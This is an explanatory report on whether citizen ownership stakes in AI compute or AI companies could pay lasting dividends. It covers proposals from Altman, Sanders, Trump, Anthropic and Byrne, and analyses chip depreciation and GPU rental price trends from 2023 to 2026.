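# Would citizen ownership stakes in AI compute pay lasting dividends?

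## What a citizen stake is and what makes a dividend last

In the spring of 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in an interview that he had lost some of his faith in universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with few or no conditions. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes him as looking instead to "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". Compute is the capacity to run AI calculations, which comes from chips in powered data centres, and equities are shares in companies. Altman's change of mind drew attention because he had helped fund a trial of cash payments. According to Asia Business Daily, he reportedly raised $60 million, including $14 million of his own, for the trial, which gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years.

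In June 2026, Cappelletti and Kim reported in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership* that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to have a half stake in the big AI companies, that Sam Altman liked the general idea but thought half was too much, and that President Trump had also embraced giving the public a stake.

A citizen stake is a claim on AI assets or their income that each citizen holds, either directly or through a public fund. A legislature can set a basic income at $1,000 a month and raise taxes to cover it, but it can't fix what a stake pays, because that depends on what the assets earn. Altman's alternative would therefore keep paying people only if AI assets earned enough for long enough.

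Weeks objects to stakes in compute because people can't pay rent with it. That is true of compute that sits in a citizen's account, but Altman's earlier version of the idea, as Asia Business Daily describes it, would have let people sell or trade their share as well as use it. Citizens could then pay rent with the proceeds if they found a buyer. Who would buy the compute, and with what money, depends on how payments move through the AI industry.

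### From the user's bill to the power station

A law firm might pay a monthly fee for software that reviews contracts. The software company runs the application the lawyers use, but it probably has no AI model of its own. It sends the contracts to a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which trains AI models and sells access to them. The developer charges by the token, the industry's unit for measuring and pricing AI use. A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one.

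The developer usually runs the model on AI chips, which are processors built for AI calculations, rented from a hosting company that owns or leases them. The rental price is what a customer pays to use one chip for one hour. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip rents for $2 an hour and produces four million tokens in that time. The developer then spends 50 cents on chips for every million tokens it sells, and has to charge more than that to cover its researchers, training runs and other bills.

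The hosting company has suppliers of its own. The OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries, lists advanced chips, networking equipment and energy among the main things that operators of AI data centres have to buy. The timing of these purchases matters a good deal for a citizen stake. The power supplier collects money for as long as the chips run. The chip designer, a company such as Nvidia that designs and sells AI chips, collects once, at the sale, and the hosting company then has a few years in which to earn the money back. (The designer passes part of its receipts on to the firms that manufacture the chips and their memory.)

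Published accounts divide the AI industry into slightly different layers. *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, by Bank for International Settlements economists Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), lists five: computing power, infrastructure such as data centres and cloud services, data, models and applications. Huang (2026), chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also lists five in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, but he leaves out data and puts energy at the bottom because every token takes electricity to produce. He places the creation of economic value at the top, in applications. This describes where AI becomes useful but doesn't establish which company ends up with the profit.

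One company often operates in several layers of the AI supply chain. Frost and colleagues looked at the annual filings of the largest listed American AI firms and found that each operated in about two of the five layers in the early 2000s and now operates in three or four. Somebody who pays for Google's Gemini app pays Alphabet for the application and the model, which Alphabet runs largely in its own data centres, on chips that it designed. No outside customer pays a rental price at any stage. A law that gave citizens a share of "the income from compute" at such a company would need a rule for how much of the subscription revenue to attribute to compute, and there is no obvious one. Frost and colleagues report each firm's market value without dividing it among the layers.

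A developer's payments for compute also don't always rise and fall with its income. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to paying cloud companies billions, while its own customers can leave at any time. The S-1 is the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. If those customers do leave, an owner of the rented chips is better protected than an owner of the developer's shares, at least until the developer can no longer pay what it owes under its contracts.

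### Economic rent

Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep an asset in use, and it usually comes from scarcity or market power. It is different from the rental price. The chip in the earlier example rents for $2 an hour. If the hosting company needs $1.60 of that to pay for electricity and upkeep, replace the chip when it wears out and give its investors an ordinary return, the other 40 cents is economic rent.

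How much counts as "needed" depends on the time period. Once a chip is installed, its owner will keep running it at any price that covers electricity and upkeep, because a chip that is switched off earns nothing. But nobody would buy another chip if they expected to cover only those running costs. Economists call the short-run surplus over running costs a quasi-rent, because it looks like free income but repays the chip's purchase price. A dividend meant to last should be judged over the longer period, with the purchase price counted as a cost.

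Rent is attractive to anyone designing a citizen stake because the public could take some of it without making compute unprofitable to supply. But rent is also the least secure part of the income. Rent from a chip shortage ends once other companies have built enough capacity, and rent from market power ends once rivals enter the market.

### What can be spent

A lasting dividend depends on the distinction between income and capital, which the economist John Hicks worked out in *Value and Capital* (1946). He defined a person's income as the most they can consume in a week and still expect to be as well off at the end as at the beginning. He chose this definition because people calculate their income to find out how much they can spend without making themselves poorer.

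His simplest case is a person with property worth £10,010 and no other source of money, when interest is 0.1 percent a week. If the person spends £10 and invests the remaining £10,000, the property is worth £10,010 again a week later, so the person's weekly income is £10.

Keeping the money value of one's property intact is a poor guide to income when interest rates are about to change, so Hicks's second definition of income is the amount a person can spend this week and expect to spend again in every later week. If prices are going to rise, the same sum will buy less each time, so his third definition requires the later spending to buy as much as this week's. A lasting dividend here is close to that third definition: a payment that can continue indefinitely without losing purchasing power, after the owner has replaced worn-out assets. Hicks admitted that he knew of no fully satisfactory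 way to choose the prices for this comparison. For a citizen's dividend, the sensible choice is the prices of what households buy, such as housing and food, because a fixed monthly allowance of tokens could cover less and less of the rent over time.

He also dealt with the kind of asset that matters most here, one that gives out after a time. The owner of a wasting asset receives more than their income, he wrote, and the difference is an allowance for depreciation. As a formula:

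**lasting payout = revenue − running costs − economic depreciation**

Revenue is what customers pay to use the asset. Running costs include electricity, repairs, staff and interest on any debt. Economic depreciation is the fall in the asset's market value over the year. It can differ from the depreciation charge in a company's accounts, because accountants usually spread the purchase price over an assumed life, and the market value may fall faster or slower than that.

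### A machine that lasts four years

Suppose a public fund buys a machine for 100. The machine earns 35 a year after running costs and is worthless after four years. The fund can pay out the full 35 each year, or it can pay out 10 and put 25 into a replacement reserve, which is income held back to replace assets as they lose value.

| | Pay out 35 a year | Set aside 25, pay out 10 |
|---|---|---|
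| Total paid to citizens after four years | 140 | 40 |
| Reserve after four years | 0 | 100 |
| Payment in year five | 0 | 10 |

Either way, the machine brings in 140. The fund that pays out everything gives citizens 40 of income and 100 of their own capital, which leaves it nothing to buy a second machine with. The other fund buys its second machine and carries on. Paying out everything would be more popular, because the fund that reinvests needs fourteen years to pay out as much as the other pays in four, and its citizens would spend the first four years watching their neighbours receive 35 a year.

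The payout of 10 depends on several assumptions. If the reserve earns 5% interest, the fund needs to set aside only about 23.2 a year and can pay 11.8. Hicks made the same point in reverse: the owner of a wasting asset must put away more when interest rates are lower. Most of the other adjustments reduce the payout. If the second machine costs 110, the reserve has to grow by 27.5 a year and the payout falls to 7.5. If the second machine costs 100 but earns only 25 a year after running costs, the fund can keep replacing it but can never pay a dividend. And if the first machine loses 40 of its value in its first year because a better one has come on the market, the formula gives a payout of minus 5 for that year, although the fund has 35 in the bank.

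The payout also depends on economic rent, which is income beyond what investors need to make buying the machine worthwhile. Investors who want a return of 8% a year would need about 30.2 a year for four years. The machine earns 35 a year, so about 4.8 of that is rent. If competitors add machines until the rent is gone, the payout drops from 10 to 5.2.

The four-year life is the assumption that matters most. A fund manager who expects three years of steady earnings has to set aside 33.3 a year and can pay 1.7. One who expects five years sets aside 20 and can pay 15, nearly nine times as much, from the same machine with the same customers. Hicks recognised that income in his sense depends on expectations, which differ from person to person, and that an accountant can check the figure only afterwards. He advised theoretical economists to do without the concepts of income and saving: "They are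 bad tools, which break in our hands." But he also thought a rough version was good enough for living within one's means, and a public fund needs no more than that, provided it errs towards setting aside too much.

He also had a rule for windfalls, which are unexpected gains in the value of what one owns. A windfall is not income for the week in which it arrives, but it raises later income by the interest it can earn. If a citizens' fund holds AI shares that rise by 1,000 in a good year, and it can expect to earn 4% on its money, the gain supports an extra 40 a year. A government that distributes the whole 1,000 is spending capital, as was the fund that never replaced its machine. Wear and tear is harder to see with shares than with machines because the company handles the replacements, but a company that pays dividends out of money it needs for new chips is also running down its shareholders'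 capital.

Several questions can help in judging a proposal. What exactly would citizens own? For how many years will the chips earn money, and what happens to those earnings as AI gets cheaper and companies build more capacity? Which companies in the supply chain keep the profit? Would the stake still pay if AI did most work? Have Alaska's and Norway's oil funds paid out money without shrinking? How would the public acquire its stake, and who would control it? How much would each person get after all deductions?

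## Identify what citizens would own

"A stake in AI" could mean any of five assets, and each pays its holder in a different way.

| What the citizen holds | What pays the holder | Who replaces worn-out equipment | Can the holder sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quantity of compute or tokens | Using it, or selling it to somebody who will | Whoever promised to supply it | Only if the supplier allows transfers |
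| Chips and data centres | Rent from the companies that use them | The owner, which here means citizens or their fund | Yes, but for less once better chips arrive |
| Shares in model developers | Dividends, or the sale of the shares | The developer, or the hosting companies it rents from | Easily if the shares trade on a stock exchange, otherwise with difficulty |
| Shares in a broad set of companies | Dividends, or the sale of the shares | Each company | Usually yes |
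| Units in a public fund | Whatever the payout rule allows | Depends on what the fund holds | Often not |

A unit in a public fund is an indirect stake in one of the other assets, so it's worth checking both what the fund holds and what citizens may do with their share. Depending on the country, a citizen might own a unit outright and be able to leave it to their children, or own nothing and receive money in years when the legislature votes to pay it.

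Most plans that politicians and companies proposed in 2026 would place company shares in a fund. None of the prominent ones would give citizens chips, and the best-known proposal to give them compute is a remark Altman made on a podcast in 2024.

### Tokens, chip-hours and percentages

Altman called his idea "universal basic compute". According to the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, he wondered aloud whether everybody might get a slice of the compute of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. TechSpot noted that he never went into further detail, so a slice could mean a fixed number of tokens, a fixed number of hours on a chip or a fixed percentage of all compute.

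At first, these promises are equivalent. The chip from the earlier example rents for $2 an hour and produces four million tokens in that time. If the whole industry supplies a billion chip-hours a month, then four million tokens a month, one chip-hour a month and one billionth of all compute are the same amount, worth $2 a month at the rental price.

Now suppose some years pass. New chips produce 40 million tokens an hour and still rent for $2, so a million tokens cost 5 cents of chip time instead of 50. Better software has doubled the output of the original chip. The industry now supplies the equivalent of five billion hours a month on the new chips.

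| Monthly promise | What the citizen now receives | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million tokens | 4 million tokens | $0.20 |
| One hour on the original chip | 8 million tokens | $0.40 |
| One hour on the newest chip | 40 million tokens | $2.00 |
| One billionth of all compute | 200 million tokens | $10.00 |

The citizen with the token allowance can still use it for everything they could at the start, such as drafting letters. But anyone who was selling the allowance to help with the rent has lost nine-tenths of that income. A promise of tokens also has to specify a model, because developers charge far more per token for their best model than for a small one, and today's best model will eventually be out of date.

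A promise of chip-hours has the same problem with hardware. The table shows 40 cents or $2 depending on whether the contract specifies a particular chip or the newest one on the market.

The percentage looks like the best deal, but it is also the most expensive to honour, because somebody has to pay for the citizen's share of all the new capacity. If a public fund owned a billionth of the industry's compute and only replaced what wore out, it would own a fifth of a billionth after this expansion. A percentage also doesn't protect citizens against falling prices. If companies build so many data centres that the rental price drops to 20 cents an hour, the citizen's five hours are worth $1, half the claim's original value.

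Altman's "slice" is probably closest to a percentage. In Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*, he explains its appeal by saying "You own like part of the productivity", and a fixed allowance of tokens wouldn't give anybody that ownership. But he was describing a percentage of the capacity behind a single company's model, GPT-7. Unless a citizen's share carried over to later models, it would lose its value when customers stopped using GPT-7.

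Chip-hour grants exist, but they go to businesses. Britain launched a £500 million Sovereign AI fund in April 2026, and according to 150sec it offers each start-up it supports up to one million hours on the country's largest AI supercomputers. This suits a start-up, which will use up the hours on a project within a few years and has little reason to care what a chip-hour sells for in 2040, but that price would matter a great deal to someone hoping for a lifelong income.

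### Why chips and company shares carry different risks

A public fund could buy chips and rent them out, or it could own shares in a model developer. With shares, the fund would still depend on many of the same data centres, but it could gain from events that hurt a chip owner.

Suppose the rental price of a chip falls from $2 an hour to $1, and running the chip costs 50 cents an hour. The chip owner's surplus drops from $1.50 an hour to 50 cents, a loss of two-thirds. For a developer that rents the chip, the cost of producing a million tokens falls from 50 cents to 25. If it can keep charging $1 for those tokens, its margin on them rises by half. But competitors may force it to cut its prices, and a developer with long contracts at the old rental price won't benefit for a while.

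If a developer fails and can't pay its debts, a chip owner can still rent the same chips to whichever rival has taken its customers. Even in a developer that survives, shareholders are paid only after the hosting companies, staff and lenders, and they receive a dividend only when the directors decide to pay one. A fast-growing company can be profitable for years and spend all its profits on expansion, so its shareholders get cash only by selling their shares.

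Shares have one big advantage for a fund meant to last, because a company replaces its own equipment and, if well run, can outlive many generations of chips.

### Shares in the wider economy

Altman's older plan, from his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, was an American Equity Fund that would collect shares from all companies above a certain valuation, not just those that provide compute. Each year, a company would hand over shares worth 2.5% of its market value, and private landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would then receive a yearly distribution of dollars and shares.

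A levy of this size transfers ownership slowly. If a company issued no other new shares, it would have transferred about 22% of its ownership to the public after ten years and half after about 27. Citizens could sell the shares they had received, but Altman suggested that the government make deals to sell or borrow against future distributions unenforceable. The idea never got beyond the essay. Three years later he was wondering whether people might own slices of GPT-7 instead, and by 2026 he had still not decided which asset they should own.

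OpenAI returned to the idea of shares in April 2026 with a 13-page paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The paper's proposed Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no investments. AI companies would provide part of the starting money, and a national manager would invest it for the long term in AI companies and other businesses that use AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) lists direct dividends to citizens among the paper's proposals and reports that Altman called the document a starting point. By June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was considering candidates for grants, but the proposal remains a starting point because a company can't set up a national fund by itself.

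A fund would hold a broad set of companies because nobody yet knows which of them will keep the profit from AI. If most of it ends up with the hospitals, banks and law firms that use the technology, a fund that owns only model developers will miss it. But a broad fund also owns many businesses that AI won't help or will ruin.

A "broad" fund may also be less diversified than it sounds. The Congressional Research Service briefing *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) names eight technology companies with large AI activities, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. Together they make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the standard index of large American companies, so a public fund that tracked the index would have more than 40% of its money in those eight.

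### The Sanders bill

The most detailed plan is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would make companies pay a tax by issuing new shares to a public fund. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, which would then own half of the company. The company would neither pay nor receive cash, and an investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%.

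Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but that describes only the first transfer. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to issue the same number to the fund, which would keep the public's stake at half. A fund that simply bought 50% of a company on the stock market would own a smaller share each time the company sold new shares to pay for data centres.

Sanders had introduced the idea to newspaper readers as a tax on "OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other companies", as Sanders put it in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. The bill reaches much further down the supply chain than those three model developers. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from one or more of these activities:

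- AI data centres, including any site with a power capacity above 20 megawatts that has either very high power per rack of servers or liquid cooling
- chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for use in AI data centres or in training or running large models
- developing, distributing or selling an AI model whose training took at least 10^25 calculations (a one followed by 25 zeros)
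- researching or making advanced robots

The bill covers chip designers and hosting companies, so it comes closer than any other current proposal to giving the public a stake in compute. That stake would be shares in the companies that own the machines, and those companies would still decide when to replace them. The bill does not cover power suppliers, and it probably does not cover a software company without its own model, like the one in the contract-review example. If applications turn out to earn most of the profits, the fund would miss much of that money.

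The bill would also require companies with both AI and non-AI businesses to split them within 90 days, which it calls structural separation. The AI company could not own, lend to or share directors with any other kind of business. Leddy notes in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that a non-AI business could not own the AI company either. For a company like Alphabet, a split would make it easier to tell what the AI business earns, because the search business would have to buy AI from a separate company, half of which the public would own. The 90-day deadline looks unrealistic, though, since large companies often take a year or more to complete this kind of separation.

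In a newspaper article, Sanders promised the government "equal representation on each company's board", but the bill is less definite. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from congressional lists, subject to Senate confirmation, and the commission would fill as many board seats as the fund's shares entitle it to elect. The fund would receive half of every class of shares, including any with extra votes, but the number of seats this would win depends on each company's election rules. The new directors would have a duty to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where this conflicted with the company's financial interests, so the people voting the public's shares would not be trying to maximise the dividend.

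The bill and its publicity differ most on the payout. Sanders's office described a 5% annual dividend in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), but the bill authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value each year, after administrative costs. Congress would have to pass a law to release the money, and could release less or none. It would also choose how to divide the money between direct payments and things like health care, education and housing. Citizens would own no units in the fund, so they would have no stake to sell.

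It's also unclear where the cash would come from. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. If the companies paid dividends worth 1% of their market value, the fund would receive $70 billion. It would have to sell shares to raise the other $280 billion, but the bill bars any payout that would require selling shares. Buybacks, in which companies purchase their own shares from investors, wouldn't provide cash to a fund that never sells.

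Sanders's office also said that if AI companies lost value "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". This is true only in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. The fund would bear half of any fall in value, and because the payout is a percentage of market value, the maximum Congress could send to citizens would also fall.

The bill, S. 4825, is unlikely to pass in its present form. Roll Call (2026) judged in June that it had little chance in a Congress under Republican control. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

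### Stakes that companies might give voluntarily

President Trump's version includes no tax. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported in June that he was discussing voluntary stakes, which would go directly to the government, and calculated that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. At a 1% dividend, that stake would pay $600 million a year.

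*'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Trump presents the plan as a way to make the American people rich, but a government stake makes nobody richer until the government decides how to use the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details as of July. Trump had ordered work on a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025. Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who points out that no such fund formally exists and that an executive order can't create one. For now, companies have no account in which to put shares for citizens.

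OpenAI may have been willing to give up a 5% stake, though again to the government, according to reports covered in early July by Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*. Prospect, a British magazine, suggested that Altman might think the stake well worth giving up if it protected OpenAI from regulation or led Washington to ban Chinese competitors. If so, the public would be getting its shares in exchange for weaker regulation or less competition.

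In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to a stockholder vote. The board may add another 2% for every 50% that the company's value rises above a set baseline, so the fund's stake could grow to 7% after the first such rise. By contrast, an early shareholder's percentage tends to shrink as a company grows and issues new shares.

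Despite its name, the fund would be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it would not belong to the public. Anthropic says it might explore large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations", and cites workers losing out to AI as an example of a problem the fund could address. A payment to displaced workers could do a lot of good, but it would be a gift from the company, and no citizen would have a right to it. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the stockholders had yet to approve the plan and that its recipients and governance were undecided.

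Some plans take money from AI companies without creating any ownership stake. In 2025 Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed a fund that leading AI companies would pay into. His office lists support for workers, affordable energy and clean water among the fund's purposes. Americans might benefit from all of these, but they would own no asset and receive no dividend.

### Britain's proposed dividend fund

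Liam Byrne, a Labour member of the British parliament, would have the state earn its stake by providing things that data-centre developers need and that the government controls or can speed up. Electricity is the clearest example. Byrne (2026) reports in *A Piece of the Machine* that 315 data-centre projects have applied to join the grid, on top of at least 500 data centres that Britain already has, and that companies such as Microsoft have been offered connection dates as late as 2033. An earlier date would be worth a lot to these companies.

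Byrne therefore wants a National AI Dividend Fund, a permanent public fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private company create value. He would build it by expanding the Sovereign AI fund, which already invests up to £20 million at a time in young companies. Such a fund could own both shares in start-ups and claims on data-centre projects. The start-ups may pay nothing for a decade, and most may fail. A claim on a working data centre could bring in cash within a year or two, but only for as long as the centre earns money.

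Other British proposals involve only shares. An article on Lib Dem Voice, a website for supporters of the Liberal Democrats, calls for a Citizens' Ownership Fund that would buy shares in leading AI and technology companies. The fund would pay a yearly dividend and preserve its capital, as Alaska's does.

Neither fund exists. Byrne made his case again in September, in an article that compared AI with Britain's North Sea oil. The following month, HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) set out the government's own terms for the industry. Its five headings cover electricity bills, local communities, environmental standards, jobs and security, but not a stake for citizens.

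## Estimate how long the chips will earn money

The machine in the earlier example could support a yearly dividend of 1.7 if it earned for three years and 15 if it earned for five. The dividend from AI chips also depends on how long they earn, but people who argue about a chip's "lifetime" often mean different things. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks. Its economic life ends when its rental price no longer covers its running costs. Its accounting life is the period over which the owner spreads the purchase price in the accounts.

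Physical wear rarely limits how long chips earn money. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, announced that it would retire its Nvidia K80, P100 and P40 chips in 2023, seven to nine years after their launch, according to Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation*. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of AI chip Nvidia sells.) But a chip can lose almost all its value while it still works. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a system that runs LLaMA-70B, a large language model, on second-hand V100s, which Nvidia released in 2018. The chips cost $60 each in a batch purchase, 99.4% less than at release.

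Each company's managers estimate the accounting life of their chips. *Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025) explains that two companies with identical chips can choose different periods if they expect to use them differently.

Chips usually stop being used to train the largest new models well before the end of their economic life. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, looked at five chip designs from the V100 onwards and found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last top-ten model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. After that, a chip can still run finished models for users, so a fund's income in later years depends on how much customers will pay for this less demanding work.

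### Why limited electricity can retire a working chip

A chip that still covers its running costs can lose its place when a data centre has no spare electricity, because it takes up power that a better one could use. Suppose a site can draw one megawatt, and its owner is deciding whether to replace all its chips:

| | Keep the old chips | Install new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 1 kilowatt | 2 kilowatts |
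| Chips the site can run | 1,000 | 500 |
| Rental price per chip-hour | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Running cost per chip-hour | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Purchase cost and investors' return, per chip-hour | Already spent | $2.50 |
| Surplus for the whole site, per hour | $600 | $850 |

Each old chip still earns 60 cents an hour more than it costs to run, but the owner makes another $250 an hour by replacing them all with new ones. For the owner to keep the old chips, they would have to rent for $1.25 an hour, about three times their running cost. If the site had spare power, the owner would keep them and add the new ones.

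Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy made this argument in *AI Chip Lifespans* in December 2025. The owner could try to sell the old chips to somebody with spare power, but Kshirsagar notes that a buyer also needs cooling, networking and expertise. Most companies that have all of these have old chips of their own to sell.

Bitcoin mining shows how quickly hardware can stop earning money. *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) cites an estimate that mining machines had an economic life of 16 months because more power-efficient ones kept arriving, although miners assumed five years in their accounts. AI chips probably earn money for longer. Mining machines all do the same calculation and compete almost entirely on electricity use, whereas an older AI chip may still have all the memory and software a customer's job requires.

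### What a well-supplied market would do

If hosting companies could buy as many new chips as they wanted, the value of an old chip would depend mainly on how much better the new ones were. In August 2026 Epoch AI estimated from sales of 24 chip designs that performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It calculated performance per dollar by dividing the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them.

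Suppose $30,000 buys a chip that does 100 units of work an hour, and a year later the same money buys 149 units. Competition between hosting companies then pushes the price of a unit of work down to 100/149, or 67%, of what it was. The old chip still does 100 units an hour, so its rental price also falls to 67%. As a formula:

**yearly fall in an old chip's rental price = 1 − 1/1.49 ≈ 33%**

Repeating this each year, and using the ends of Epoch AI's interval as well as the central estimate, gives the share of the original rental price that remains:

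| Age of the chip | 36% a year | 49% a year | 66% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 74% | 67% | 60% |
| 2 years | 54% | 45% | 36% |
| 3 years | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| 4 years | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| 5 years | 21% | 14% | 8% |

A chip that starts out earning $2 an hour and costs 50 cents an hour to run would stop covering its running costs after about three and a half years at the central rate, or between 2.7 and 4.5 years across the interval. Its economic life depends nearly as much on the electricity bill as on Nvidia's next product. If the running cost were 25 cents an hour, the chip would last a little over five years at the central rate.

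If the rental price changes once a year, this $2 chip earns a surplus of $1.50 an hour in its first year, 84 cents in its second, 40 cents in its third and 10 cents in its fourth. More than half of its total surplus arrives in the first year. A fund that put a quarter of the purchase price into its replacement reserve each year, as in the earlier machine example, would set aside far too little at the start, when its surplus was largest.

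The 33% figure assumes that new chips and the power to run them are available without a wait, and that customers value a unit of work equally on old and new chips. Epoch AI measured performance from specification sheets, but real performance depends on software, memory and networking. It also counted only the price of the chip. Including buildings would favor old chips, because buildings don't get 49% cheaper each year, while including electricity would favor new chips, because they do more work per unit of power. Epoch AI priced the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves at roughly their procurement cost, so the average looks somewhat better than an outside buyer could get.

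Inflation makes a small difference. The 49% is in constant 2025 dollars, but customers pay rent in dollars that aren't adjusted for inflation. Without that adjustment, Epoch AI's figure is 45%, which implies a fall of 31% a year and leaves about 23% after four years.

Rental value is also unlikely to fall smoothly each year, because chips improve in jumps. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300. An owner might therefore collect steady rent for one or two years, then suddenly lose almost half the chip's rental value.

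For comparison, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that national accountants assume software lasts three to five years, which implies a loss of 33% to 55% a year. The paper is mainly about AI models, which never wear out but lose value when rivals release better ones. A fund that held shares in model developers instead of chips would depend on assets that go out of date at least as easily.

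Resale prices fit the derivation only loosely. *DumpsterCluster* reports that by March 2026 a second-hand A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, sold for $1,900 on eBay, about 16% of its original price. A fall of 33% a year would have left about 10%. But the V100, which is two years older, had kept only 0.6% of its original price, while the derivation predicts about 4%. Resale value probably drops faster than rent near the end of a chip's life because a buyer is paying for the few profitable hours that remain. A fund that expects to sell its old chips to help pay for new ones should sell them early.

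### What rental prices did from 2023 to April 2026

The longest public record is for the H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. It comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI developers find chips to rent. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives both a composite of prices across the market and the middle range of prices for one-year contracts, in dollars per chip-hour:

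| Period | Composite | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| April–June 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| October–December 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | Not given | $2.10–2.70 |

From the second half of 2023 to October 2025, the composite fell by 57%, or about 34% a year, which is almost exactly the derived rate. The match is partly luck, because more than a quarter of the composite's value had gone by the second quarter of 2024, when chips were barely improving per dollar. That early drop must have come mostly from the end of the 2023 shortage. The midpoint of the one-year contracts, which make up far more of the business, fell by about 24% a year.

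The one-year price then reversed its fall, and its midpoint rose by about 35% between January and April 2026, to $2.40. If it had followed the derivation since late 2023, it would have been about $1.10. Blackwell chips already made up about 79% of the spending in Epoch AI's data for the last quarter of 2025, so the older chip became more expensive even though the better one had arrived in bulk.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the reversal mainly to demand, especially from AI agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which use many tokens on long tasks. Memory prices also rose several-fold, server makers raised their prices by more than the increase in memory prices justified, and some hosting companies postponed new data centres. By March customers could hardly find an H100 to rent for any length of time, and some were renewing contracts at the price they had agreed two or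 three years earlier.

These events violated the derivation's assumptions about supply. When new chips are scarce, an old chip's rental price depends on what the next customer in line will pay. If new servers also cost more, a dollar buys less performance than the 49% trend implies, which supports old chips' rental prices for as long as the higher server prices last.

Rental prices for newer chips rose faster than the H100's. Tunguz (2026) reports that the B200 went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April on Ornn's index. Its premium over the H200, an improved H100, widened from 28 cents to $1.80 over the same weeks, so the H200's price rose by about 55%.

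### Why the indexes disagree, and where prices stood in December

Whether AI chips still look like a good investment can depend on which price index you check. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed rentals at $2.74 an hour with a median advertised price of $3.53. The index gave more weight to larger rentals at specialist hosting companies, while the median came from 36 listings whose prices nobody had necessarily paid.

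Contract length causes even bigger differences. SemiAnalysis's composite was almost flat from January to March, while its one-year contract price rose by about a third. Hosting companies seldom change their on-demand prices, so a shortage first appears as a "sold out" notice. An index of posted prices can therefore stay flat while customers can't rent anything.

The publishers also count different deals. SemiAnalysis gives the big cloud companies more weight than small marketplaces, adds a survey for the H100 and rejects implausible jumps. Ornn's index uses only completed transactions (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). A citizen fund should track prices from completed deals of the length it expects to sign.

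The spot price of renting a B200 was 28% higher in November 2026 than in May. Prices rose 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts. These figures come from Silicon Data, another index publisher, and were reported in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news item from 4 December. B200 prices rose clearly more than H100 and A100 prices.

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200's implied rental price at $9.52 an hour on 28 November, which is hard to reconcile with the other indexes. If the B200 had still rented for Ornn's $4.95 in May, a 28% rise would have brought it to only about $6.34.

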